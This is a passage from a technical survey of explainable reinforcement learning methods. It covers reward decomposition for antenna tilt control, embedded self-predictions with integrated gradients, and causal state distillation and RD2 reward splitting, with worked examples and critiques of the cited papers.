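Terra and colleagues report in their abstract that they addressed the biases by adjusting the reward weights. Neither the abstract nor the patent application gives figures for signal quality or throughput before and after the change, although one of the paper's reviewers had asked for key quantitative results in the abstract. Neither document establishes that the antenna agent was retrained. The abstract refers to reconfiguring the agent, and the patent application presents changing the weights without retraining as an advantage of the method. There is good evidence that the attributions located the cause of the imbalance, but much weaker evidence that the correction improved the network.

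### What new weights do to old values

BEERL makes such a correction easy because the reward weights are outside the neural network, so a developer can edit them and this can immediately change the agent's choices. But every component Q-value includes rewards from later steps, and the network learned to predict those rewards for an agent that keeps acting under the old weights.

A small invented example shows the consequences. An agent controls an antenna that can be in a high, middle or low position. The antenna starts high, and the agent has two decisions left, each of which can move it by at most one position. After each decision, the agent earns points for the antenna's new position: 5 for coverage and 2 for quality when high, 3 and 3 in the middle, and 1 and 8 when low. Rewards are not discounted.

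| Plan | Coverage | Quality | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay high twice | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Tilt down, then back up | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Tilt down twice | 4 | 11 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

The agent trains with weights of 0.8 for coverage and 0.2 for quality, so it learns to stay high and to return there from the middle. Its component values for tilting down at the first decision are 8 for coverage and 5 for quality. The quality value does not include the 11 points from tilting down twice, because the learned policy would turn back after the first tilt.

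Now the developer sets both weights to 0.5. The agent values staying at 7.0 and tilting down at 6.5, so it stays, although tilting down twice would earn 7.5. A retrained agent would learn to tilt down twice.

With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the agent does tilt down, by 5.9 to 5.8. It tilts down again at the second decision, since the low position is now worth 5.9 and the others at most 3.0. It ends up with 4 points of coverage and 11 of quality, but its explanation for the first move still predicted 8 and 5. An attribution table for that move would have rows and columns that add up correctly, but it would divide twice as much coverage among the inputs as the users will receive.

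Changing the weights without retraining does have some justification. If the component values are exact for the old policy $\pi$, multiplying them by the new weights $w'$ gives the exact Q-value of $\pi$ under the new reward. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that picks the action with the highest such value, and let $V$ be the expected future reward from a state. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, then guarantees that

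$$V^{\pi'}_{w'}(s)\;\ge\;V^{\pi}_{w'}(s)\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

The reweighted agent is therefore never worse than the old one by the new standard, though it may still be worse than a retrained agent, as the example shows. The guarantee holds only if the component values all describe the same policy, so it does not apply to an agent trained with HRA.

The patent application does mention that the network may need retraining if the developer wants to raise the engine weights, because no input contributes significantly to those rewards. The antenna example shows that the problem is wider, since its component values are exact and still become wrong for the new policy.

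Retraining can reuse the agent's old experiences, because BEERL's replay buffer stores the reward components separately. An agent using the drQ rule can calculate new totals for these experiences and continue learning from them. It will also need new experience, because the new policy may lead to situations that the old one seldom reached. A developer who is satisfied with the reweighted behaviour could instead keep the policy fixed and re-estimate its component values. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) presents a method of this kind, which estimates decomposed future rewards for a controller after its training. The paper applies the method to computer systems such as video streaming and uses the results to guide reward design.

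### Later research on tilt control

Terra defended his doctoral thesis at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in February 2026, while working at the telecommunications company Ericsson. He had previously used feature attribution to find the causes of network faults, but concluded that it did not show operators how to fix them. He then tried counterfactual explanations, which describe the changes needed for a different outcome, and these significantly reduced violations of service agreements in an emulated network. In the thesis he presents combining attribution with reward decomposition as a way to identify and mitigate bias, and he intends reward-based explanations for technical users.

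*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates explanations in words for other users. The researchers tested it in three open-source environments and on a telecommunications task, which was antenna tilt according to Terra's thesis. The method sorts each input into levels such as low and high, groups similar states in which the agent took the same action, and lists the conditions that the frequent states in each group share. A language model translates the user's question into a database query, but a fixed template produces the answer. When the researchers had language models summarise the data, the models left some of it out.

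They then turn the explanations into rules and use the rules to choose actions, so they can count how often the rules agree with the agent and measure how well the rules perform in its place. They found this performance satisfactory on certain tasks. This test is more demanding than a focus value because it compares an explanation with the agent's behaviour instead of a developer's expectations. However, a rule such as "tilt down when signal quality is low" leaves out the reward the agent is pursuing, so it can't show that one reward has too much weight.

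In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Optimization*, Ruggeri (2025), another doctoral student at KTH and Ericsson, tested two existing methods on the tilt problem. One explains which action an agent takes in which state, and the other explains the agent's long-term goal. The thesis also introduces temporal policy decomposition, which divides expected outcomes by time step. For the reweighted antenna in the example, this forecast would show the new policy's coverage falling from 3 points at the first step to 1 at the second. The total of 4 would not show when the drop occurs.

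*Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2024) uses Shapley values to estimate how much each antenna, rather than each input feature, contributes to a shared reward. The researchers simulated a base station with three antennas, each controlled by its own agent. To estimate an antenna's contribution, they ran the simulator twice from the same state with the same random seed, once with the antenna on and once with its power set to zero, while varying which other antennas took part.

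In one test the antennas served 4, 8 and 16 users. The estimated contributions were nearly proportional to these numbers, with a cosine similarity of 0.9997, where 1 means identical proportions. Equal contributions would have scored 0.88, so the higher score is evidence that the estimates reflected the differences in users served. In another test the antenna with the highest percentage of well-served users did not contribute the most, because a different antenna covered a larger area.

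The reward in this simulation is the percentage of users with both good signal quality and good coverage. It can't be split into a quality reward and a coverage reward, because a user with only good quality or only good coverage isn't counted. An attribution table that adds up by component would therefore require a different reward.

Ericsson also reports a successful trial of reinforcement learning for antenna tilt in the live network of the Spanish operator MásMóvil. The reward for each cell included the effects on its closest neighbours. Terra said in an interview for TECoSA's *Successful PhD Defence* (2026) that Ericsson had selected a method from his research on explanations for one of its products. He did not name the method, and his research also covers counterfactual and textual explanations, so it is unknown whether network engineers use attribution tables to set reward weights.

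## Embedded self-predictions: when objectives combine non-linearly

An attribution table adds up because the reward is a weighted sum. A strategy game that gives 1 point for a win and nothing for a loss has no such sum. Damage to the enemy's base makes a win more likely, but how much it helps depends on the state of the agent's own base. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) therefore had the agent learn how to combine such factors. One neural network predicts quantities that people can understand, such as future damage to each base, and a second network turns these predictions into a Q-value.

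### Predicting more than rewards

A Q-value adds up future rewards. A generalized value function (GVF) adds up any measurable quantity in the same way. If $F(s,a)$ is a list of such quantities at each step, its GVF under the policy $\pi$ is

$$Q_F^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k F(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\right].$$

*Offline Learning of Counterfactual Predictions for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an ordinary value function as knowledge about one aspect of a task, and GVFs as extending that knowledge to other aspects and time scales. Lin and colleagues call the quantities in $F$ features, but "outcomes" is clearer because the agent predicts them rather than observing them as inputs.

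A component Q-value is a GVF whose outcome is a reward component, but a GVF can also predict other outcomes. If the outcome is 1 whenever a cart is near the edge of its track and 0 otherwise, the GVF is the discounted number of steps the cart will spend there. If the outcome is the change in a variable from one step to the next, the undiscounted sum is the variable's total future change. The discounted sum differs from this total because later changes count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a change 100 steps later counts for only 37 per cent of its size.

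### A model that predicts its own behaviour

The embedded self-prediction (ESP) model computes

$$Q(s,a)=C\bigl(Q_F(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the learned combining function. The predictions are embedded in the sense that the state can affect the Q-value only through them. A separate predictor running beside an ordinary agent could also forecast what follows each action, but the agent might choose for unrelated reasons.

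The predictions have to describe what will happen under the agent's own greedy policy, and that policy depends on the predictions. Lin and colleagues handle this circularity with a variant of DQN that they call ESP-DQN. For each stored experience, an older copy of the two networks picks the best next action $a^+$ and supplies two targets:

$$y_F=F+\gamma\,Q'_F(s',a^+),\qquad y_C=r+\beta\,Q'(s',a^+).$$

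The first trains the prediction network and the second trains $C$, with $\beta$ as the discount factor for rewards. As in drQ, every prediction uses the same next action, the one with the highest total value. Errors in the Q-value adjust only $C$. If they also adjusted the prediction network, training could turn the predictions into whatever numbers made the Q-value easiest to compute, and a label such as "damage to the top base" would no longer be accurate.

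Lin and colleagues prove convergence for a version that replaces both networks with tables. A function $h$ sorts the vectors of predictions into finitely many buckets, and each bucket holds one Q-value. The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, with the step sizes that ordinary Q-learning requires.
- The function $h$ is locally consistent, so a small enough change in a vector leaves it in the same bucket.
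- The outcomes and buckets are "Bellman sufficient". If two state–action pairs share a bucket after an exact one-step update of their predictions, the same update of their Q-values must also give equal results.

Then for any tolerance $\epsilon>0$, there is a finite $K$ such that, if the older copy is refreshed every $K$ steps, with probability 1 the policy converges to the optimal one and every prediction ends up within $\epsilon$ of its value under that policy. The proof relies on the targets staying fixed between refreshes. The predictions settle first, and once they stop changing buckets, the Q-values can settle too. Whether the result also holds for $K=1$ is an open problem.

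These conditions are strict. Bellman sufficiency has to hold for any estimates, including predictions that all start at zero. After one update from zero, each prediction equals the immediate outcome and each Q-value equals the immediate reward plus a constant, so the outcomes must already determine the reward. With more than one bucket, local consistency can't hold everywhere because some vectors lie on a boundary, but the proof needs it only for the vectors that the updates produce. The theorem does not cover neural networks.

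### From the rejected action to the chosen one

Suppose the agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$. Let $X_a$ and $X_b$ be the two vectors of predictions and $\Delta=X_a-X_b$ their difference. If $C$ were linear, multiplying each difference by its fixed weight would explain the preference. For a non-linear $C$, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients with the rejected action's predictions as the baseline:

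$$\theta_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\bigl(X_b+\alpha\,\Delta\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

Outcome $i$ then contributes $\theta_i\Delta_i$, and the contributions add up to $Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)$. Because the two actions are the end points, no base values are left over, unlike in BEERL's contrasts.

One example is $C(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ might be the number of units that survive and $x_2$ the damage each one does. The chosen action's predictions are $(3,2)$ and the rejected action's are $(1,4)$. On the line between them, $x_1=1+2\alpha$ and $x_2=4-2\alpha$. The slope of $C$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages 3, and the slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which averages 2.

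| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Rejected action | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Difference | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Weight | 3 | 2 | |
| Contribution | +6 | −4 | +2 |

The averaging is essential. The slopes at the chosen action alone, 2 and 3, would give contributions of +4 and −6, and their sum of −2 would wrongly imply that the rejected action is better.

Unlike reward weights, the weights $\theta_i$ change with the pair of actions, so one can't read them as the agent's general priorities. One also can't compute the contributions for a pair of actions by adding contrasts through a third action. Suppose the third action's predictions are $(1,2)$. The contributions are $(+4,0)$ for the chosen action against the third, and $(0,-2)$ for the third against the rejected action. These add up to $(+4,-2)$, while the direct comparison gives $(+6,-4)$. Both total 2, but they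 divide it differently between the two predictions.

### What soundness guarantees

Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if it consists of the differences $\Delta$ and a set of weights $W$ such that

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=W\cdot\Delta.$$

The paper describes a sound explanation as a certificate for the agent's preference, meaning that it accounts for the whole preference. Comparing predictions does not meet this standard, because a large difference in some outcome may hardly affect the Q-value.

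But the definition is one equation with as many unknowns as there are outcomes. In the example, the weights $(1,0)$ are also sound and credit the whole preference to $x_1$, while $(0,-1)$ are sound and credit it to $x_2$. The case for the weights $(3,2)$ must therefore rest on the properties of integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only methods of this kind, which accumulate gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy a short list of axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the proof cited for this claim applies to functions that never decrease, whereas neural networks can decrease. They restored the result by adding an axiom that no attribution may be negative if the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input.

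The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) carries over by replacing the components' advantages and disadvantages with the contributions $\theta_i\Delta_i$. In the example, +6 outweighs −4, so the MSX is $x_1$ alone. "Sufficient" means less here than it does for a linear sum, however. Let

$$C=x_1x_2-x_3,$$

with predictions of $(2,2,1)$ for the chosen action and $(0,0,0)$ for the rejected one. The contributions are +2, +2 and −1, so either of the first two outcomes is an MSX. But if only $x_1$ improved and $x_2$ stayed at 0, the value would be −1 and the agent would prefer the other action. In a linear sum, removing the advantages outside the MSX can't reverse the preference.

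### Three domains

Lin and colleagues tested the model on lunar lander, cart-pole and Tug of War, a two-player game they built in StarCraft II. The lunar lander outcomes were leg contact, engine use, a safe landing, and changes in distance, velocity and angle. Cart-pole kept its standard reward of 1 per step. That reward has no components to separate, so the outcomes were whether the cart and pole were in safe or dangerous regions.

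In Tug of War, each player has one base in each of two lanes. Before every 30-second wave, the players buy buildings that produce three types of unit, each of which beats one of the others. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's bases. If neither player has done so after 40 waves, the owner of the weakest base loses. One agent predicted 17 outcomes: the damage each type of unit would do to each of the four bases, which base would end up weakest, and whether the game would last 40 waves. Another predicted 131, including income and surviving units.

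The researchers compared ESP-DQN with an ordinary DQN and with a DQN that had the same two-part structure but no outcomes to predict, training each ten times. In lunar lander and cart-pole, all the agents performed about equally well by the end of training. In Tug of War, the ESP agents did at least as well as the others, and the 17-outcome agent won nearly every game. The DQN with the same 17-number bottleneck consistently failed to learn. Predicting outcomes evidently helped, but it also gave the ESP agents information during training that the other agents did not receive.

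Lin and colleagues checked the predictions by running simulations from test states, trying every action and measuring what followed under the agent's policy. The mean squared error was small by the end of training in all three domains. In cart-pole it rose at first, because outcomes are easy to predict when the agent drops the pole at once. The test states came from the agent's own play, so the results give little evidence of accuracy in situations that it rarely meets. An explanation also depends on differences between two predictions, which can be wrong even when each prediction is nearly right. The 131-outcome agent sometimes predicted negative numbers of surviving units.

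### The flaws that the explanations exposed

A mirror test in cart-pole revealed the clearest fault. With the cart near the right edge and moving right, the agent pushed left, and its MSX consisted mainly of the danger at the edge. Lin and colleagues then reversed the sign of every input, which put the cart near the left edge and moving left. The agent still pushed left, but this time the pole's angle dominated the MSX. They concluded that the agent had not learned the importance of the left boundary, presumably because it had seldom been there in training.

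In Tug of War, an agent faced a large attack on its bottom base from an unfamiliar opponent. It had enough money to defend, but it bought a single building and lost. The contributions showed that the agent gave some weight to the better defence offered by an alternative purchase, but more to the damage it expected to do in the top lane. The opponent it trained against had never beaten it with such an attack, so Lin and colleagues recommend training against more varied opponents.

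This diagnosis leaves two possible faults. The agent may have predicted damage in the top lane that it would not survive long enough to inflict, or it may have predicted the future correctly but combined the predictions badly. Simulating the game against the new opponent would distinguish the two, because the model makes its predictions in one step and combines them in another. Lin and colleagues report no retraining to confirm either diagnosis.

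Lin and colleagues also judged for themselves whether the explanations made sense. In lunar lander, the explanation was that the agent preferred the main engine to the left engine because of its effects on velocity and landing, which is plausible because the left engine would have worsened a dangerous spin. When a contribution looked odd in another state, they suggested that it might be arbitrary or might reflect a subtle benefit of landing later. These judgements don't test the explanations, because an observer can rationalise both plausible and odd results. Lin and colleagues left user studies to future work.

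### Reaching the inputs

In the mirrored cart-pole state, the contributions do not show whether the prediction network failed to use the cart's position, or used it correctly and $C$ gave the resulting prediction too little weight. The ESP model attributes a preference to predicted outcomes but does not attribute those outcomes to inputs. BEERL links the two, but only for rewards that combine linearly.

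One could try to complete the chain by attributing each predicted difference $\Delta_j$ to the input features, relative to some baseline state $s'$, and multiplying the results by $\theta_j$. The products add up to

$$\sum_j\theta_j\bigl[\Delta_j(s)-\Delta_j(s')\bigr]=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)-\sum_j\theta_j\,\Delta_j(s').$$

The last term is the problem. In the earlier example, suppose the predictions in the baseline state are $(1,1)$ for the chosen action and $(1,2)$ for the rejected one. The differences have changed by 2 and −1 from the baseline, so multiplying by the weights 3 and 2 gives chained attributions that total 4. This total matches neither the preference, which is 2, nor its increase of 3 from the baseline value of −1, because the weights come from comparing two actions while the input attributions come from comparing two states.

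Even when the totals agree, multiplication can credit the wrong input. Suppose an agent can send its reserves or hold them back, and the inputs are the number of reserve units, 3, and their strength, 2. The predictions are $(3,2)$ for sending them and $(0,2)$ for holding them back. $C$ again multiplies the two predictions, so the preference for sending is 6. Because only the first prediction differs between the actions, the product rule with a baseline of zero units and zero strength assigns all 6 points to the number of units and none to their strength, although the agent would have no reason to send units with no strength. The rule treats the weight of 2 on the first prediction as a constant, but that weight comes from the strength input.

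An exact chain follows both networks along a single path. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, derived it for the internal units of image and text classifiers and called it conductance. Applied to an ESP agent with a fixed action, and with $H_j(s)$ as the prediction for outcome $j$, it gives

$$T_{ij}=(s_i-s'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial C}{\partial x_j}\bigl(H(z)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial s_i}(z)\,d\alpha,\qquad z=s'+\alpha(s-s').$$

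Because the chain rule applies at every point $z$, before the integral, summing over the outcomes gives the ordinary integrated gradient for input $i$, as Lundstrom and colleagues set out. The whole table adds up to $Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)$. If $C$ is linear, each cell is a fixed weight times an input's attribution for one prediction, as in BEERL.

For the reserves, subtracting the table for holding back from the table for sending gives 3 points to the number of units and 3 to their strength. This divides the credit more fairly between the inputs, but it changes the contributions of the outcomes. Strength now contributes 3, although its prediction is the same for both actions and the original contrast gave it zero. The exact chain explains why a preference exists in this state and not in the baseline state, while Lin and colleagues' contributions explain how the two actions differ within this state.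 Both actions start from the same inputs, so no path through the inputs leads from one action's predictions to the other's. An engineer who wants both explanations should show them separately, because their totals for each outcome may not agree.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) give a faster approximation for Shapley-type attributions in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They divide the credit for each intermediate value by the change in that value from baseline to input, then multiply by each input's contribution to that change. They prove that the attributions at every stage add up to the change in the final output, provided that each model's attributions add up to the change in its own output. In their example, a simulated bank bases a lending decision partly on credit and fraud scores from other companies. Explaining the bank's model alone shows only that the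 scores mattered. Explaining the whole chain of models also shows which factors affected the scores, such as how recently the applicant had missed payments, but the companies must use a consistent set of baselines. The method extends DeepSHAP, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the version published in 2022 that it is also biased.

Lundstrom and colleagues offer some evidence that the individual cells of an exact chain are meaningful. In a picture of two traffic lights, they found the internal units through which one light contributed to a classifier's output. When they removed the top 1 per cent of these units, the attributions shifted to the other light, while the classifier's confidence stayed high. One could test an ESP agent similarly by disturbing the inputs that appear to drive one prediction and checking whether the preference changes as the table implies.

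Other researchers have linked inputs to predictions by splitting the reward over time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent to predict each of its next $N$ rewards separately, and can then measure how an input's importance varies over that period. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* also splits its step-by-step forecasts by reward component, but requires the components to combine linearly.

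### The cost of choosing the outcomes by hand

Lin and colleagues expected objections to their hand-designed outcomes, because deep learning usually spares the designer from specifying what a network should represent. They reply that without such outcomes, explanations have to rely on displays of low-level inputs, such as saliency maps, which people interpret subjectively. They add that in many applications, meaningful quantities already exist or experts can supply them with reasonable effort. Most of their own outcomes came directly from the simulators' state variables and reward terms, which supports this claim.

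Listing outcomes takes effort, and a missing outcome can limit how well the agent plays, because $C$ must give the same Q-value to any two situations with the same predictions, however different they are. Adding outcomes has drawbacks too, since the 131-outcome agent learned less steadily than the 17-outcome one and its explanations filled 11 groups of charts.

The list also limits an explanation to the outcomes it contains. Lin and colleagues inferred that the agent that neglected its bottom base was saving money for later purchases in the top lane, but none of its 17 outcomes measured money. The contributions showed only that the agent expected to do damage in the top lane.

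## Causal state distillation: learning which state factors drive each reward

BEERL and the strategy game's saliency maps link inputs to rewards only after the agent has finished learning. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trains additional networks, while the agent learns to play, to identify which parts of the screen determine each reward component. These parts serve as the explanation. One version receives only the total reward, so it must also learn to divide it into components.

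### Objections to saliency maps and reward bars

A saliency map computed after training shows which parts of the input a network's output is sensitive to, but people have to invent the reason. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment by Atrey and others with Breakout, a game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The maps highlighted the area around a tunnel through the wall, which suggested that the agent aimed for tunnels. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks near the tunnel, the highlight disappeared, contradicting that interpretation. Lu and colleagues also object that saliency maps come from image classification and ignore the rewards and goals that shaped the agent.

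Reward decomposition shows the agent's goals, but Lu and colleagues object that it doesn't link them to parts of the state and that the designer has to know the reward components in advance. The saliency maps for the strategy game had already linked goals to parts of the state, but only for components the designer had named.

### One mask for each reward

The input is a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels. A convolutional network $\psi$ turns it into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell describes one region of the screen. For each reward component $c$, another network produces a mask $m_c(s)$, with values near 1 for cells that should count and near 0 for the rest. Multiplying the two cell by cell gives the factor for that reward:

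$$z_c=m_c(s)\odot\psi(s).$$

Training pushes these factors towards three properties. The first, causal sufficiency, means that $z_c$ contains everything needed to determine its reward. In the version called R-Mask, a small network predicts the immediate amount of each reward component, $\hat r_c$, from $z_c$ and the action $a$. Training then minimises the gap between the sum of these predictions and the total reward $r$:

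$$\Bigl\|\sum_c \hat r_c(z_c,a)-r\Bigr\|_2.$$

In the other version, Q-Mask, the designer supplies the separate rewards, and each component Q-value takes only its own $z_c$ as input. Training on the ordinary Q-learning error then makes the factors sufficient. Both versions use the same next action for every component, as drQ does.

Sparseness means that a factor contains no more than it needs. Lu and colleagues maximise

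$$\sum_c H(s\mid z_c),$$

where the conditional entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about the full state that remains once $z_c$ is known. Since this is hard to calculate for images, they instead penalise the total size of each mask and its logarithm.

For orthogonality, they minimise

$$\sum_{c\neq k} I(z_c;z_k),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one factor reduces the uncertainty about the other. Without this loss, every mask could settle on the same part of the screen.

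Q-Mask ties each factor to a reward by design. R-Mask doesn't label its masks by reward, so the researchers inspect them after training to decide which mask belongs to which reward.

### What the user sees

The user sees the game screen with one mask per reward, next to bars for the component Q-values of each action. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with Gopher, a game in which a farmer earns 0.8 points for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling its holes. In one state, the agent moved left instead of moving left and striking. The reward difference explanation was +0.396 for the gopher reward and −0.047 for the ground reward. One mask covered the farmer and the gopher, and the other covered the ground. At the next step the agent earned both rewards, and R-Mask predicted them as 0.827 and 0.199. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agent had moved left to set up the double reward.

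However, R-Mask trains its masks to predict the immediate reward, while the bars include all future rewards. A hole at the far end of the screen can't produce a reward at the next step, so a mask may omit it even if the agent is already running towards it. The masks also don't give each feature a positive or negative number of points, as an attribution table does.

Lu and colleagues chose to explain immediate rewards after an experiment with Grad-CAM, a saliency method for convolutional networks. Just after the agent filled a hole, the map for the ground reward's Q-value highlighted the scoreboard, while the map for the predicted immediate reward highlighted the ground and the farmer. The researchers say the first map presents an effect as a cause, and they consider the second more informative. But the Q-network may have relied on the scoreboard, in which case the first map exposed a fault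 in the agent. R-Mask's cleaner masks would not reveal this fault, because R-Mask's Q-functions still receive the full state.

### Results in two Atari games

Lu and colleagues tested both versions on Gopher and on Ms. Pac-Man, where the three rewards are 0.25 for a dot, 1 for an energy pill and 5 for a ghost. They also trained "Lite" versions without the sparseness and orthogonality losses. Fidelity is the percentage of decisions that stay the same when the Q-functions receive the masked state instead of the full one. Sparsity is the fraction of the input that the masks keep.

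| Game | Method | Fidelity | Sparsity | Orthogonality | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | R-Mask | 84.6% | 0.106 | 9.43 | 14.54 |
| Gopher | R-Mask Lite | 79.9% | 0.488 | 2.80 | 12.48 |
| Gopher | Q-Mask | | 0.782 | −0.24 | 13.56 |
| Gopher | Q-Mask Lite | | 0.468 | 5.63 | 12.17 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | R-Mask | 65.8% | 0.435 | −8.45 | 27.86 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | R-Mask Lite | 88.2% | 0.932 | 32.74 | 29.65 |
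| Ms. Pac-Man | Q-Mask | | 0.0003 | 27.42 | 19.75 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Q-Mask Lite | | 0.826 | 41.06 | 29.94 |

R-Mask gets the best result in Gopher, where its masks keep about a tenth of the input and still lead to the same action 85 per cent of the time. In Ms. Pac-Man, about a third of the decisions change, so the masks often leave out something the agent uses. Q-Mask's masks in that game shrank almost to nothing, and its score was a third lower than the Lite version's.

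The orthogonality scores are hard to interpret. Lower values are better according to the text, but the caption of the results table says higher values are better. On either reading, the extra losses improved R-Mask's orthogonality in one game and worsened it in the other. The formula in the appendix doesn't resolve this. It adds the sizes of two masks and subtracts their overlap, which gives the area they cover together and so can't be negative, but two of the eight scores are negative.

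The effect on playing strength is also uncertain. Plain reward decomposition scored 15.62 in Gopher, slightly more than R-Mask. But in a separate comparison after 10 million steps, R-Mask led 8,671 to 7,881 in Gopher and 6,962 to 5,810 in Ms. Pac-Man. Lu and colleagues call that comparison rough because the training conditions differed.

They relied on their own judgement to interpret the masks and left a user study to future work, so their objection to saliency maps also applies to their masks. For example, they described one Ms. Pac-Man move both as evading a ghost and as running into it for points.

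### A grid where the right answer is known

Monster-Treasure is a four-by-four grid in which the agent gains 2 points for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for landing on a monster. The state has six coordinates, two each for the agent, the monster and the treasure. The correct mask for the treasure reward therefore keeps the coordinates of the agent and the treasure, and the mask for the monster reward keeps those of the agent and the monster.

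Over ten runs, Q-Mask's masks deviated from these answers by 0.51 on average, compared with 1.91 for R-Mask's. Lu and colleagues consider masks with a deviation below 1 effective. They infer that giving the agent only the distilled factors helps to separate the state. But Q-Mask also received the separate rewards, while R-Mask had to work them out from the total, and this alone could explain the difference.

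R-Mask can predict individual rewards wrongly because its training loss measures only their sum. For a move down onto an empty cell, it predicted +0.28 for the treasure reward and −0.26 for the monster reward. Both should be zero, but the errors nearly cancel when added. If the treasure error persisted for ten steps, with the discount factor of 0.95 used in the Atari experiments, it would add about 2.2 points to the treasure's component Q-value, more than the treasure is worth.

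The "correct" masks are correct only for immediate rewards. With the same discount factor, a treasure two moves away in a straight line is worth 1.90 points. If the monster stands in between, the agent needs a four-move detour, and the treasure is worth only 1.71. A treasure Q-value that doesn't depend on the monster's position is the same in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Q-Mask therefore gets a higher mask score for discarding information that accurate component Q-values need.

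### Splitting a reward by its inputs

*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) had already solved a version of this grid using only the total reward. Its main aim was faster learning, and it came from a different group than the ESP model. Its masks identified the right coordinates for each reward. When the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster in the same step, the total reward was 0, but RD2 predicted separate rewards of +1.92 and −1.84.

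A total reward can be split in endless ways. One could halve it, or assign all of it to one component and nothing to the other. RD2 chooses among the possible splits by the inputs that each component needs. For a proposed component $r_i$, the minimal sufficient sub-state $s_i$ is the part of the state that predicts $r_i$ as well as possible while containing the least information. The best split into $K$ components then minimises

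$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}H(s_i)\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{K}r_i=r\ \text{ and no } s_i \text{ is contained in another.}$$

The last condition excludes both bad splits, because two halves of the reward need identical inputs and a component that is always zero needs none. It also rules out moving half the treasure reward into the monster component, because the remaining half would then need only inputs that the monster component already uses.

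Two earlier methods split the reward according to the agent's behaviour. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) looks for rewards that an agent can collect separately, so that pursuing one earns little of the others. According to Lin, Yang and colleagues, this requires a simulator that can be reset to any state. They add that *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) can calculate its component rewards only for experience generated by its own policy. RD2's components depend only on the state and action, so a developer can reuse them to train another agent.

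When a designer has only a single score and no obvious list of objectives, they can use RD2's criterion to search for components that each rely on few inputs and differ in which inputs they use, then name them. Someone still has to choose how many components to look for. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* found that three components beat two in some games, including Seaquest, while in Gopher and Asterix two did about as well as three or better. These comparisons measured scores, and the number of components that speeds up learning may not be the easiest to understand.

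Some rewards have no valid split. The reward $x_1x_2$, for example, cannot be written as a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. At least one component needs both inputs, which include whatever the other component uses, and this breaks the condition. The training losses only penalize violations, so the algorithm will return two components anyway. An analyst should check whether each component stays near zero when its supposed cause is absent, and keep the reward whole if either does not.

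The results for Gopher show why this check matters. Lin, Yang and colleagues describe one component as the ground reward and the other as the gopher reward, but the ground component responded more strongly when the agent caught a gopher than when it filled a hole. It predicted 0.21 and 0.24 for catching a gopher, compared with 0.12 and 0.11 in two examples of filling a hole.

### When one input serves two rewards

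The agent's own position matters for both the treasure and the monster, so sufficiency requires it in both factors, and the factors can't be fully orthogonal. If two factors both reveal a variable $X$, their mutual information is at least the entropy of $X$. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of 16 cells, its position has an entropy of 4 bits, so the orthogonality loss can fall below 4 bits only if one of the factors is insufficient. The designer's weights on the losses determine which property is sacrificed.

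Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap is inevitable, and Q-Mask did keep the agent's coordinates in both masks. RD2 kept them too, but with much larger values in one mask than in the other. Its losses favour this imbalance. For two masks $m_1$ and $m_2$, the loss that encourages different factors is

$$-\log\sum_l\max(0,m_{1,l}-m_{2,l})-\log\sum_l\max(0,m_{2,l}-m_{1,l}),$$

where $l$ runs over the inputs. To simplify, let each object be one input, in the order agent, monster, treasure. The correct masks $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ give a loss of 0. If the agent's value in the second mask falls to 0.2, the loss improves to −0.59. The size penalty improves as well, from 1.39 to 0.88. Yet no information has gone, because the next layer can multiply the input by five. A user would wrongly conclude that the agent's position matters less for the treasure than for the monster.

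Soft masks are therefore an unreliable measure of importance, and the network may still use an input whose mask value is small. A better test would be to set that value to exactly zero, retrain the reward predictor and compare its errors with the original predictor's.

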